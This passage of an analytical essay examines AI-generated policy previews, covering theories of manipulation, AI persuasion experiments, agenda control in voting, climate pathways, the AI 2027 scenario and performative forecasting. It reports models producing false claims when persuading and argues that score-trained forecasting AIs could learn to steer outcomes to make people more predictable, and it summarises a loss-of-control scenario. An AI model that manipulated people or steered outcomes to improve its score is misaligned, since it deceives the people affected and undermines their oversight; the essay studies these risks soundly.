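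The third account treats manipulation as trickery. The philosopher Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if too much of it goes to something less relevant. By this standard, the film about the flood victim could be fair to a resident who thought the dike could never fail, but unfair to one who already understood the risk and came away terrified. The map would be trickery only if the council had chosen its numbers or colours to mislead. The personalised film is trickery because the AI chose its subject to sway the resident, whether or not it was relevant to the flood. If she depended on an oxygen machine, a film showing the power failing would be just as personal, but it would show her something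 she needs to know.

The trickery account seems the most useful for judging previews, because researchers can measure at least some of what a preview does to people's beliefs. But it doesn't explain nagging either, which fits better with another account that treats manipulation as a form of pressure. People also seem to resent pressure in some AI-generated disaster images. Philosophers disagree about whether a manipulator has to know that the belief or emotion is faulty. Noggle thinks so, while Jason Hanna thinks it only has to be faulty. Hanna's version is better suited to AI. If software picks the film about dying alone because similar films won votes elsewhere, perhaps nobody decided to exploit the resident's fear, but she has still been tricked. In 2025 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a right against manipulation, which he applies to AI and deepfakes.

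The same reasoning applies to the doctor's film of advanced dementia. If it corrects a patient's false belief about the disease, its emotional force doesn't make it manipulative. But the film is manipulative, even if the footage is real, if the doctor chose a scene of unusual distress because it makes people refuse treatment. The difference matters because many medical ethicists hold that consent obtained by manipulation isn't valid.

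### Why plain facts aren't neutral

Defenders of vivid previews point out that a dry number can mislead too. A resident may read that her house has a 1% chance of flooding each year, remember it correctly and feel nothing. She may never consider that her mother, who sleeps on the ground floor, couldn't climb the stairs to escape a flood. If emotions can be faulty because they don't suit the situation, feeling too little is as much a fault as feeling too much.

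Any way of presenting the number also influences how people react to it. A 1% chance each year is the same risk as a 26% chance over 30 years, but the second sounds much worse. Similarly, there is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a "90% survival rate" than one described as having a "10% fatality rate". Velleman's point that the same facts can leave people with different desires depending on how they are represented therefore applies to tables as well as films.

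Choosing a format for its influence can be manipulative, though some people conclude that it can't be, because every format influences the audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man on a crowded underground train. Passengers there can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

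Even without a neutral format, a council can compare formats by how closely people's beliefs match the evidence after seeing them. A combination may work best. For example, if the chance of a flood over 30 years is 26%, and residents guess 5% after reading "1% a year", 60% after watching the film and 30% after both, the council should use both. This comparison is less useful for judging emotions, because the evidence doesn't establish exactly how afraid someone should be of a 26% chance.

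Research on AI persuasion gives another reason not to assume that a factual format is safe. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with language models that tried to change their minds about political issues. The researchers told the models to use one of several strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. Giving facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be persuasive.

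But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to make up information, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. More likely, a model producing as many supporting facts as possible runs out of true ones.

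*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models were 4.6 points more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions. The models' advantage disappeared when the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, which cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

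So a chatbot that answered residents' questions about managed retreat with 37 claims could mislead them even though, unlike a tear-jerking film, it appealed openly to their reason. There would be little reason to call it manipulative under the bypassing and hidden-influence accounts, but it would be manipulative under the trickery account if the claims were false or if residents took the number of arguments as a sign that the case was strong.

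Personalisation has added little so far. In the 2025 experiments, giving models information about a person's views and background made them more persuasive by less than half a point on average. But those models argued about politics in text. A film built around a person's private fears might persuade her more, and even if it didn't, the council would still have tried to manipulate her.

### Tests for a fair preview

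Researchers could test a preview in several ways before a council uses it. They have tried some of these tests, mostly on persuasive messages that weren't designed as previews.

**Does its emotional weight match the risk?** A preview should worry people more when the outcome is more likely or more serious. Researchers could test this by showing two groups previews for different houses, one with a 1% yearly flood risk and the other with a 0.1% risk, and comparing how worried each group is. Pictures that show any house flooded on request would probably fail, since both groups would see the same water. The sea-level maps that reassured people are a partial test. Worry fell more outside the flood zone than inside it, as it should, but it shouldn't have fallen inside the zone at all unless people there had been too worried before.

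**Are rival futures equally vivid?** Carroll's students each imagined only one winner, and that was enough to tilt their predictions. Some of the studies described earlier did show people two futures in the same format, such as the letters from 2050 and the simulated future selves. The same format doesn't guarantee equal vividness, though, because a disaster may be easier to picture than a town where nothing went wrong. A stricter test would show half the viewers a close-up film of retreat and a distant one of the dike, and swap the styles for the other half. If people preferred whichever future they saw in close-up, the style would be making the choice. No study covered here has done this. (Futures that nobody depicts at all are a matter for the next section.)

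An unlikely disaster shown as vividly as an ordinary day will seem too likely, so equal vividness can conflict with matching emotional weight to risk. The council can avoid this by giving each policy an equally vivid film and, within each film, giving each outcome screen time in proportion to its probability. With a 26% chance of a flood over 30 years, the film about the dike could follow four households, one of which floods.

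**Does the judgement survive a change of medium and a delay?** Researchers have applied both parts of this test to AI persuasion. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. A conversation can also contain more information, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the medium. The vote on The Hague's park came closer to isolating it, and the outcome was the same with or without virtual reality headsets.

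Delay makes a bigger difference. About 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people in the 2026 study again after five to ten months, the models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. If Delta voted on the evening of a persuasive preview, the vote would record a shift in opinion that might mostly vanish within a year.

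How long the effect lasts doesn't prove whether the influence was fair, because people can forget important truths and keep believing falsehoods. A better test would be to wait a few months, give residents the same facts again in a different medium, and then ask for their judgement. If they still favoured retreat, neither the mood of the evening nor a failure of memory would explain it.

**Does the viewer accept the influence once she knows how it works?** This test is for detecting hidden influence. The council would tell the resident that an AI chose her film because she had said she feared dying alone, and ask whether she still wanted to rely on her reaction to it. Labels that disclose the use of AI are a much weaker version of this test, because they identify who made a message but not how it influences people. Environmental advertisements lost support when people learned that AI had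 made them, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

A small experiment suggests that a fuller explanation might help. In *The availability heuristic revisited*, 28 students recalled examples of something and then estimated how often it happened. Their estimates were lowest when they believed that an irrelevant part of the situation had made recall easier, so they seem to have discounted how easily the examples came to mind. A resident who realises that she can picture the flood so clearly only because of the film might likewise lower her estimate of the risk. No study covered here has tried this with an AI-made preview.

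The timing of the explanation would matter, because the film may have helped to win the resident's approval. Researchers could explain the film's influence to a random half of the viewers beforehand and to the other half afterwards, and compare their reactions. Even then, a resident can only accept or reject the influence she has been told about. If the preview also contains false claims, her consent won't correct them, and the experiments with chatbots suggest that she won't notice them herself, so someone else has to check the facts before she sees it.

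## Who chooses which futures are shown

Suppose Delta's previews pass all these tests. Each one is accurate, and none gives an outcome more emotional weight than it deserves. The people who commissioned them still have a lot of power over the result, because someone has to decide:

- which options to preview
- which outcomes to measure
- whose lives to show
- how far ahead to look
- which assumptions to use by default

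Nobody can avoid these choices, since every preview has to end in some year and measure something. Suppose retreat costs \$600 million upfront and nothing afterwards, while a higher dike costs \$150 million upfront and \$8 million a year to maintain.

| What the preview counts | Dike | Retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Costs over 25 years | \$350 million | \$600 million |
| Costs over 75 years | \$750 million | \$600 million |
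| Costs over 75 years, discounted at 3% a year | \$388 million | \$600 million |

Economists often discount future costs, counting them for less the later they occur. At 3% a year, a dollar spent in 75 years counts as about 11 cents. The arithmetic in all three rows is correct, but the dike comes out ahead in the first and third and behind in the second. A resident who saw only one row couldn't tell that another would reverse the result.

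The choice of whose life to show can matter as much. A buyout pays the owner of a house, so a preview that follows the owner shows her arriving inland with a cheque, while one that follows her tenant shows someone who has lost his home and may have received nothing.

### The order of the votes

Now suppose the council asks residents to choose between three strategies, and the residents form three equal groups. The first group wants the town to stay as it is. The second strongly opposes a higher wall between the town and the sea. The third wants to leave, and thinks raising the houses would add a lot of stairs without removing the dangers of living on a floodplain.

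| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A (higher dike) | B (raised houses) | C (retreat) |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Two thirds of residents prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is a voting cycle, in which the majority's preferences are inconsistent even though each resident's ranking is consistent.

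The council previews two strategies and holds a vote, then previews the third and puts it against the winner.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

The strategy that enters last always wins. An official who wants retreat only has to say that the retreat preview isn't ready yet.

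Residents who anticipate this can vote tactically, but the order of the votes still decides the result. In the first row, group 1 can work out that if the dike wins the first vote, it will lose the second to retreat, which group 1 likes least. If group 1 votes for raised houses instead, raised houses win both votes. The same reasoning leads to retreat in the second row and the dike in the third.

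The council could preview all three strategies first, then hold a vote between each pair. That wouldn't produce an overall winner, but residents would learn that for every strategy, a majority prefers one of the others. They could then agree on how to break the tie.

### How far an agenda can lead

McKelvey (1976) proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that if no option can survive a vote against every other, a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other. His theorem applies when options differ along at least two dimensions, such as how high to build the dike and how many houses to move. It assumes that each voter has a favourite combination, prefers options closer to it, and votes honestly between two options at a time. Under these conditions, someone who sets the agenda and knows what everybody wants can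 get any result.

An option that no other can beat is rare when voters compare options on several dimensions. According to *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979), one exists only when voters' favourites are arranged in an unusual way, such as in perfect symmetry around one point.

McKelvey later extended the theorem to a much wider range of preferences. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) adds that an agenda can end at an option that everyone thinks is worse than another. This can happen if Delta's three options are joined by a fourth, the same dike at twice the price. Every group ranks it just below the ordinary dike. Retreat beats the ordinary dike, raised houses beat retreat, and the expensive dike beats raised houses. If the voting stops there, the town has chosen the expensive dike, although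 every resident would rather have the ordinary one.

Real preferences are often less disordered than this. If residents disagree mainly about how much of the town should move, raised houses are the middle option, and most people who want retreat would rank them second. If group 3 did so, raised houses would beat both alternatives, whatever the order of the votes. Cycles among three options are uncommon even when preferences have no pattern. If three voters each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6%, would produce a cycle. Later work on models like McKelvey's found that it is much easier to steer votes towards the centre of opinion than away from it.

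An agenda-setter also needs to know how people would vote, and officials usually don't know this. Simulated respondents might change that, because officials could privately test every order of votes on a simulated town and then announce the one that gave the result they wanted. Today's simulations would sometimes be wrong, but a rough estimate may be good enough when the majorities are as large as two thirds.

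Shepsle's response to McKelvey is to vote on one dimension at a time. Delta would first settle the height of the dike and then the number of houses to move. This limits the outcomes an agenda can produce, but someone still has to define the dimensions.

Leaving an option out can change the result even when majority preferences don't form a cycle. In the orderly version of the town, raised houses would beat every other option. But if the council never previews them, two thirds of residents will vote for retreat over the dike.

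### How carbon removal entered the climate pathways

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, relies on a small set of shared emissions pathways. The most disputed choice in climate policy was to include the lowest of these pathways, rather than to leave one out. *The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) describes how the IPCC came to use it.

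In 2006 the IPCC decided to have outside modellers produce its scenarios, so that it could assess them neutrally. The modellers built each new pathway to reach a chosen end point, the extra energy that greenhouse gases would trap in 2100, in watts per square metre. At a meeting in 2007, experts disagreed about whether the lowest pathway should end at 2.9 or 2.6. Only one modelling group had produced a 2.6 pathway, and even that group doubted it was technically feasible. Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others replied that leaving it out would itself be a political act, because nobody would then assess that future or the policies leading to it.

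The 2.6 pathway depended on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Farmers would grow fuel crops on vast areas of land to absorb carbon dioxide, and power stations would burn the crops and bury the carbon. Nobody had tested this at anything like the scale required. After a special committee checked the pathway's logic and calculations and four modelling groups reproduced the result, it was added to the set.

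Beck and Mahony argue that the 2.6 pathway made limiting warming to 2°C look possible, and that this evidence informed the 2015 Paris Agreement. The pathway also made carbon removal a normal part of policy debate, perhaps ahead of deeper immediate cuts. They point out that the IPCC's earlier scenarios had emphasised social plausibility, whereas the committee asked whether the 2.6 pathway was technically sound and reproducible. A plan to emit too much now and remove the excess later leaves more of the work to future generations and requires less of the countries that emit the most today.

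This history can't show what governments would have agreed in Paris without the 2.6 pathway. Policymakers, especially in the EU, had already been asking for very low pathways, so they influenced the pathways as well as being influenced by them. Governments also had other reasons to put off cutting emissions, such as hoping other countries would make the cuts.

Modellers had themselves called for a more open debate. PBL's *Nature Energy article* summarises a paper in which researchers at PBL, a Dutch environmental research institute, called on governments to decide explicitly how far to rely on carbon removal. In scenarios likely to keep warming below 2°C, greenhouse gas emissions have to fall by 40% to 60% between 2010 and 2050 if the world eventually removes more carbon than it emits, and by 60% to 75% in the few scenarios where it doesn't. The researchers added that it would be very difficult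 to meet the Paris targets without any carbon removal. If so, the models' reliance on carbon removal reflected a real constraint and not just promotion of the technology.

Later work gives both sides some support. Hilaire, Minx and colleagues (2019), in *Negative emissions and international climate goals*, reviewed 138 studies and found that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires carbon removal. They also found various 2°C scenarios without any explicit removal technology, but these required more severe early emissions cuts. In most of the scenarios they reviewed, BECCS was the only explicit removal technology the model could use.

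A default can also determine how much carbon dioxide removal a model uses. *The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets* (Johansson, Azar and colleagues, 2020) found in two models that the amount of net removal depended largely on how the modellers had represented the target. Suppose the limit on total emissions is 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the limit applies only in 2100, emissions in the model can reach 1,300 billion tonnes by 2070, with 300 billion removed afterwards. If the total may never exceed 1,000 billion, the model has to cut emissions earlier. A minister who reads only the summary is unlikely to know which rule the modellers used.

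Modellers may also narrow the range of futures without being told to. *Navigating the political* (2022), a study of how modellers responded to the 1.5°C goal, describes a dilemma between widening the range of options and respecting what they saw as political sensitivities.

### AI 2027

Several modelling groups produced the climate pathways, but a single story can also reach people in power. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and soon far surpass humans. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the United States keeps racing China and humanity loses control of AI, and another in which the United States slows down and keeps control.

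The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reports that almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, and that team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, and Vance has said so himself in an interview. This is good evidence that the scenario got attention at the highest level, but none of it shows that the scenario influenced a government decision. Some commentators saw the scenario as an argument for slowing down, while others feared that officials would conclude they had to beat China.

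Readers who accepted the story up to the split had only two endings to compare, and neither showed AI progress stalling or staying gradual. The authors said the slowdown ending wasn't their recommendation, and they published a fuller proposal in July 2026, more than a year later. Axios reports that it calls for an international deal to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, with companies in several countries developing AI slowly and openly. The original scenario didn't include this option.

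Relying on one story also makes a warning easier to dismiss. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the critic Gary Marcus, who had earlier called the scenario a work of fiction, reports that one of its creators had moved the date back, which annoyed the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan. Officials who have seen only one scenario may drop the subject when its date is pushed back, even though a later date doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. They would have less reason to do so if they had read five scenarios with different dates.

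### Asking a language model for futures

A council could ask a language model for several futures instead of relying on one author. Suppose an official types, "What could Delta do about rising seas?" The model will probably list the options that planning documents mention most, such as dikes, raised buildings and retreat, because its training makes such answers likely. She hasn't specified a date, a measure of success or a group of residents, so the model fills these in. Its answer may stop at 2050 and count damage in dollars because many similar documents do. If she passes the list on, she will have made most of the decisions described at the start of this section without noticing.

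Asking the model again may not help much. If floating houses appear in 2% of its lists, an official who requests ten lists has only an 18% chance of seeing them. With a hundred lists the chance rises to 87%, but few officials will read that many. The problem grows if many towns use the same model, because planning departments that would probably have overlooked different things on their own would then tend to overlook the same ones.

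No study covered here has measured how narrow a range of futures language models propose. Simulated people disagree with each other less than real people do, which is some reason to expect their plans to be too similar as well. Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by asking several models and several groups of residents to propose futures for the same town. Judges who didn't know the source of each proposal would merge the duplicates, and the researchers would then count how many distinct futures each source produced and how many it missed.

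A model might also do better than people at proposing options if the official asked it for 200, or only for options that no earlier list contained. But someone would still have to cut the 200 down to the few that the council can preview.

The foresight practitioner who commented on Forethought's "scenario planning on tap" is more worried about how it would affect officials. In the practitioner's experience, much of the value of scenario planning comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future, and it is unclear how often anyone reads the resulting report. If software does the work and officials are told "the computer has handled it, these are the 4 options", they may lose the skill of exploring possible futures and feel less close to the people who will live in them. The list may also leave out options that only someone with local knowledge would have thought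 of.

The practitioner adds that many British civil servants are trained in these techniques, and that the training may come to look like an unnecessary expense. These predictions are based on experience rather than measurement, and the practitioner doesn't consider any of these problems fatal. As a precaution, officials and residents could write down the futures they imagine before they open the software, and then use the model to add to their list. Forethought's tool would let users try their own interventions, but this would help only users who still come up with some.

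### Nominations, rivals and published assumptions

One remedy is to let the public nominate futures. Delta could promise to preview any option that gets 200 residents' signatures. Nomination can widen a list, as it did when Meinshausen and Hare argued for the 2.6 pathway, though they were experts at an expert meeting and a tenant in Delta would have less influence. But nomination doesn't check whether an option is feasible, and the pathway they defended relied on an unproven technology. Whoever shortens the list still decides much of what is shown. Hamburg's residents proposed 161 sites for refugee housing and the city recommended six, although it published its reasons. A well-organised group could also nominate several versions of its favourite option, and the overpriced dike shows how an extra version can win.

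Another remedy is to commission rival simulators. In the climate case, four groups reproduced the 2.6 pathway, and all four relied on BECCS. Their agreement showed that the calculation worked, but it was weak evidence about whether there were better ways to reach the end point, because all four had been given the same one and used similar models. Two language models could likewise agree just because they were trained on much the same text. Rival simulators would be more useful if each team could choose which options to simulate and what to measure, and if people who opposed the council's preferred option could commission one.

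Publishing the assumptions wasn't enough in the climate case. According to Beck and Mahony, the modellers were quite open about their critical assumptions, but such warnings often don't reach the people who use a model's results. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a senior IPCC scientist, acknowledged that an IPCC report had included negative emissions "not in a fully transparent way". The IPCC has since tried to make the assumptions and data easier to find. It would help more to put the key assumption in the preview itself, next to its alternative, much as PBL did with its two ranges for 2050. Delta's preview could show the cost of the dike over 25 and 75 years on the same page.

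### Three preconditions for simulations in policy

In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) propose three rules for generative social simulations of whole populations. They worry about accurate simulations as well as faulty ones. An accurate simulation of immigrants could help a government design better services for them or find the most effective way to drive them out.

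Luo and colleagues' first rule is not to treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Records of how such groups behaved may reflect past discrimination, so a simulation can match the records and still present the effects of discrimination as a fact about the group. They would let these simulations play a significant role only if developers had worked with the community on the data, checked the results against what its members report, and disclosed what the model can't capture. Otherwise, developers should leave the group out and disclose the omission prominently. This avoids misrepresenting the group, but the preview then doesn't show what would happen to it. If Delta had no adequate simulation of its tenants, residents would see only the owners' future unless the council found out what would happen to tenants in some other way, such as by interviewing them.

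The second rule is not to simulate people without their participation. Luo and colleagues think the people affected should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes and the assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model, and should be able to contest its interpretation afterwards. They don't think it is enough to show people the results and ask for comments. This rule addresses agenda-setting more directly than any of the other remedies. The Hamburg workshops would have only partly met it, because residents could choose sites but not the target or the rules.

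Participation has limits too. Participants can disagree about the agenda, and a vote on which futures to preview can cycle just like a vote on the futures themselves. Future generations can't take part. Luo and colleagues also want to count any difference between a simulation and a community's reports as a failure of the model. This goes too far, because people report well on how they live now but often mispredict how they will feel after a change.

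The third rule is not to simulate without accountability. An official record should state who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it. The party that commissioned it shouldn't control the validation, and the people affected should have a formal way to challenge its use. Luo and colleagues also ask developers to publish and update reports on how they built each simulation and how people have used it.

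The paper proposes the rules but doesn't test them in a real policy process. The climate case suggests that a record alone isn't enough, since the reliance on BECCS still surprised many people after the committee had published its reasoning. A record is more useful when someone can act on it. If Delta's record showed that an official had held back the retreat preview until the last vote, residents with a right of challenge could demand a new vote with all three previews available.

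## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A preview may change the future just because people see it, even if Delta's residents agree on what to preview and can challenge the result. If the council publishes a forecast that the shore district's school has a 70% chance of closing by 2035, some parents will move away early, and the school will lose pupils. A forecast is called performative if publishing it changes the probability of what it forecasts.

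Let p be the probability the council publishes for an event, and g(p) the event's actual probability once people have read the forecast. The forecast is self-consistent if p = g(p), meaning it is still right after people have reacted to it.

### Climbing, choosing and missing

Suppose g(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, so each 10 points added to the published forecast add 6 points to the real chance of closure. The council publishes 20%. Parents react, and the real chance becomes 32%. The council corrects its forecast to 32%, which raises the chance to 39%, and the next correction raises it to 44%. Each correction closes 40% of the remaining distance to 50%, where the forecast and the real chance agree. The council could then claim that its forecast was accurate, even though the chance of closure would have been only 20% if it had published 0%.

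The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his invented example, the Last National Bank is sound until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton notes that the prophet will cite what happened as proof that he was right all along.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a bank run a formula. A newspaper's AI publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and the actual probability becomes:

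g(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

This curve is roughly S-shaped, and it has three self-consistent forecasts: 10%, 60% and 90%. The newspaper could publish any of them and be right, so its choice largely decides whether the bank survives. The 60% forecast is unstable. If the newspaper publishes 50%, the chance becomes slightly less than 50%, and repeated corrections lower the forecast to 10%. If it starts at 70%, repeated corrections raise the forecast to 90%.

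Sometimes any forecast becomes wrong once it is published. Suppose the province gives a school emergency funding whenever the published chance of closure is at least 50%. The school has a 20% chance of closing with the money and an 80% chance without it. Any published forecast below 50% is then too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high. Merton called a prophecy that prevents its own fulfilment "suicidal".

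### When a correct public forecast exists

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people react to a forecast, and if the forecaster adjusts it to allow for their reactions, they will react to the adjusted forecast, and so on forever. In 1954, Herbert Simon proved that a published election forecast can be correct even if voters react to it, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved the same for public forecasts of market prices.

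A square graph with p along the bottom and g(p) up the side illustrates the proof for a single probability. A forecast is self-consistent where the curve for g meets the diagonal, the line where g(p) equals p. The curve can't start below the diagonal, because probabilities can't be less than 0, and it can't end above it, because they can't be more than 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. The province's funding rule breaks the curve at 50%, where g drops from 0.8 to 0.2 and jumps over the diagonal.

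The proof doesn't show how to find the forecast. Suppose drivers avoid a road if they read that it will be jammed, so that g(p) = 1 − p. A forecaster who starts at 20% and keeps correcting herself will publish 80%, then 20%, then 80%, and never get closer to a correct forecast. But if she knew how drivers react, she could publish 50% the first time and be right. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani complained that the philosopher Roger Buck had misunderstood their theorem as a claim that repeated corrections eventually lead to a correct forecast.

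This means the forecaster has to know the whole reaction, including how far people believe her (Palacio-Vera, 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*). Delta's council could hardly measure that by publishing false numbers and watching what parents do. It could try the false numbers on a simulated town instead, but simulated people in Park's experiments reacted to messages several times as strongly as real people did, so the simulation might greatly exaggerate the effect of publishing. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) showed that in more realistic economic models, even of well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

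Breaks in the curve are common because officials often act on thresholds. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed level. It proves that a forecaster can still be right on average by choosing between forecasts at random. In the province example, the forecaster could publish 50% for half of the schools and 49.9% for the other half. The average forecast would be about 50%, and about half of the schools would close.

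This would be nearly useless to parents. The real chance is 20% for one group of schools and 80% for the other, so every forecast is wrong by about 30 points. Perdomo makes the same criticism of his own result, showing that such forecasts can pass a very wide range of accuracy checks without explaining any of the variation in outcomes.

### Why accuracy can reward steering

In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced a general theory of the problem in *Performative Prediction*. One of their examples is a bank that predicts whether borrowers will default. If it predicts a high risk, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

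A predictor can be good in two senses. A *stable* predictor has the lowest error on the outcomes that follow its own use, so retraining it on those outcomes produces the same predictor. An *optimal* predictor has the lowest error when each predictor is judged on the outcomes it would itself bring about. The two are the same for a forecast that doesn't affect its outcome, such as tomorrow's weather, but they can be very different for a performative forecast, which does affect its outcome.

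For the school where g(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the stable forecast is 50%. These are the expected Brier scores (lower is better) of several forecasts:

| Published forecast | Actual chance of closure | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 20% | 32% | 0.232 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The only forecast that comes true has the worst score. To see why, we can split the expected score into two parts:

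expected score = g(1 − g) + (g − p)²

The first part measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the second how far the forecast is from the real chance. A forecaster who can't affect the outcome can only reduce the second part, so she does best by publishing her honest estimate. A performative forecaster can also reduce the first part by making the outcome more certain. Publishing 0% adds 0.04 to the second part because the forecast is off by 20 points, but takes 0.09 off the first because the school's future becomes easier to predict.

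The usual guarantee that forecasters don't gain by exaggerating therefore depends on the assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes him.

When a forecast has less influence on the outcome, the distortion is subtler. If g(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p, the self-consistent forecast is 30%, but the forecaster gets the best score by publishing about 23%, which makes the real chance about 29%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly self-consistent unless it is at an extreme. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecast was often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

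Requiring self-consistent forecasts doesn't solve the whole problem, because the score can still favour some of them over others. In the bank example, the expected Brier score is 0.09 for a forecast of either 10% or 90%, so a forecaster who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer the future in which the bank survives.

If developers train an AI by trial and error to improve its score, and enough people act on its forecasts, training could favour forecasts that make people more predictable, even if nobody intends this. The bots in today's forecasting tournaments probably have little influence of this kind, but a system that every council and insurer felt obliged to consult, as Forethought expects, would have much more.

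The incentive to change outcomes also depends on how developers train the system. If they treat each recorded outcome as fixed and only ask which forecast would have fitted it best, the system gains nothing by changing the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a system this way leads to a stable predictor if people's reactions to the forecasts are weak and smooth enough and the measure of error has a suitable shape. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal predictors are also close to each other. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) note in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that without such conditions, a stable predictor can be far from optimal.

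### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Medical predictions can have these effects because doctors use them to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients who would benefit most.

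Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and that radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours:

| | Slow-growing: survive | Fast-growing: survive | Model's discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Hospital follows the model | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Discrimination is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5. Following the model leads to 20 more deaths within six months, yet the model appears to have improved.

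A helpful model can also look inaccurate. If doctors give extra treatment to the patients it identifies as high-risk, and the treatment works, many of those patients will survive and the model's warnings will look like false alarms. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw this model and keep a harmful one that predicts accurately. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in the setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because it hasn't changed any outcomes.

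The paper's evidence consists of proofs, simulations and this example, so it shows that accuracy can hide harm but not how often it does. The conditions for such harm do exist in medical practice. Doctors use a prognostic score for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid aggressive treatment of patients with a poor outlook, on the assumption that such treatment would be futile.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prophecy can cause trouble even if it doesn't change the outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to die, and she would have died anyway, their prediction was right, but nobody can learn from her death whether treatment would have worked. Similarly, if Delta stops repairing the sewers in a district because a forecast shows it emptying, and it does empty, the council won't know whether repairs would have saved the district. *Artificial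 intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would leave less data to learn from, and a town that always acted on its forecasts might have almost none.

No study covered here tracked how seeing a policy forecast changed what officials did. The closest case is the IPCC's 2.6 pathway, whose effect on governments is uncertain.

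Merton gives historical evidence about beliefs rather than published forecasts. White trade unionists in America excluded Black workers because they believed Black workers were strikebreakers. Thousands of Black workers, shut out of the unions and many jobs, took the work employers offered during strikes, which seemed to confirm the belief. Merton argues that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, because strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in industries where unions had admitted them. Those unions may have differed in other ways too, but the timing supports his explanation.

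### Removing the reward for steering

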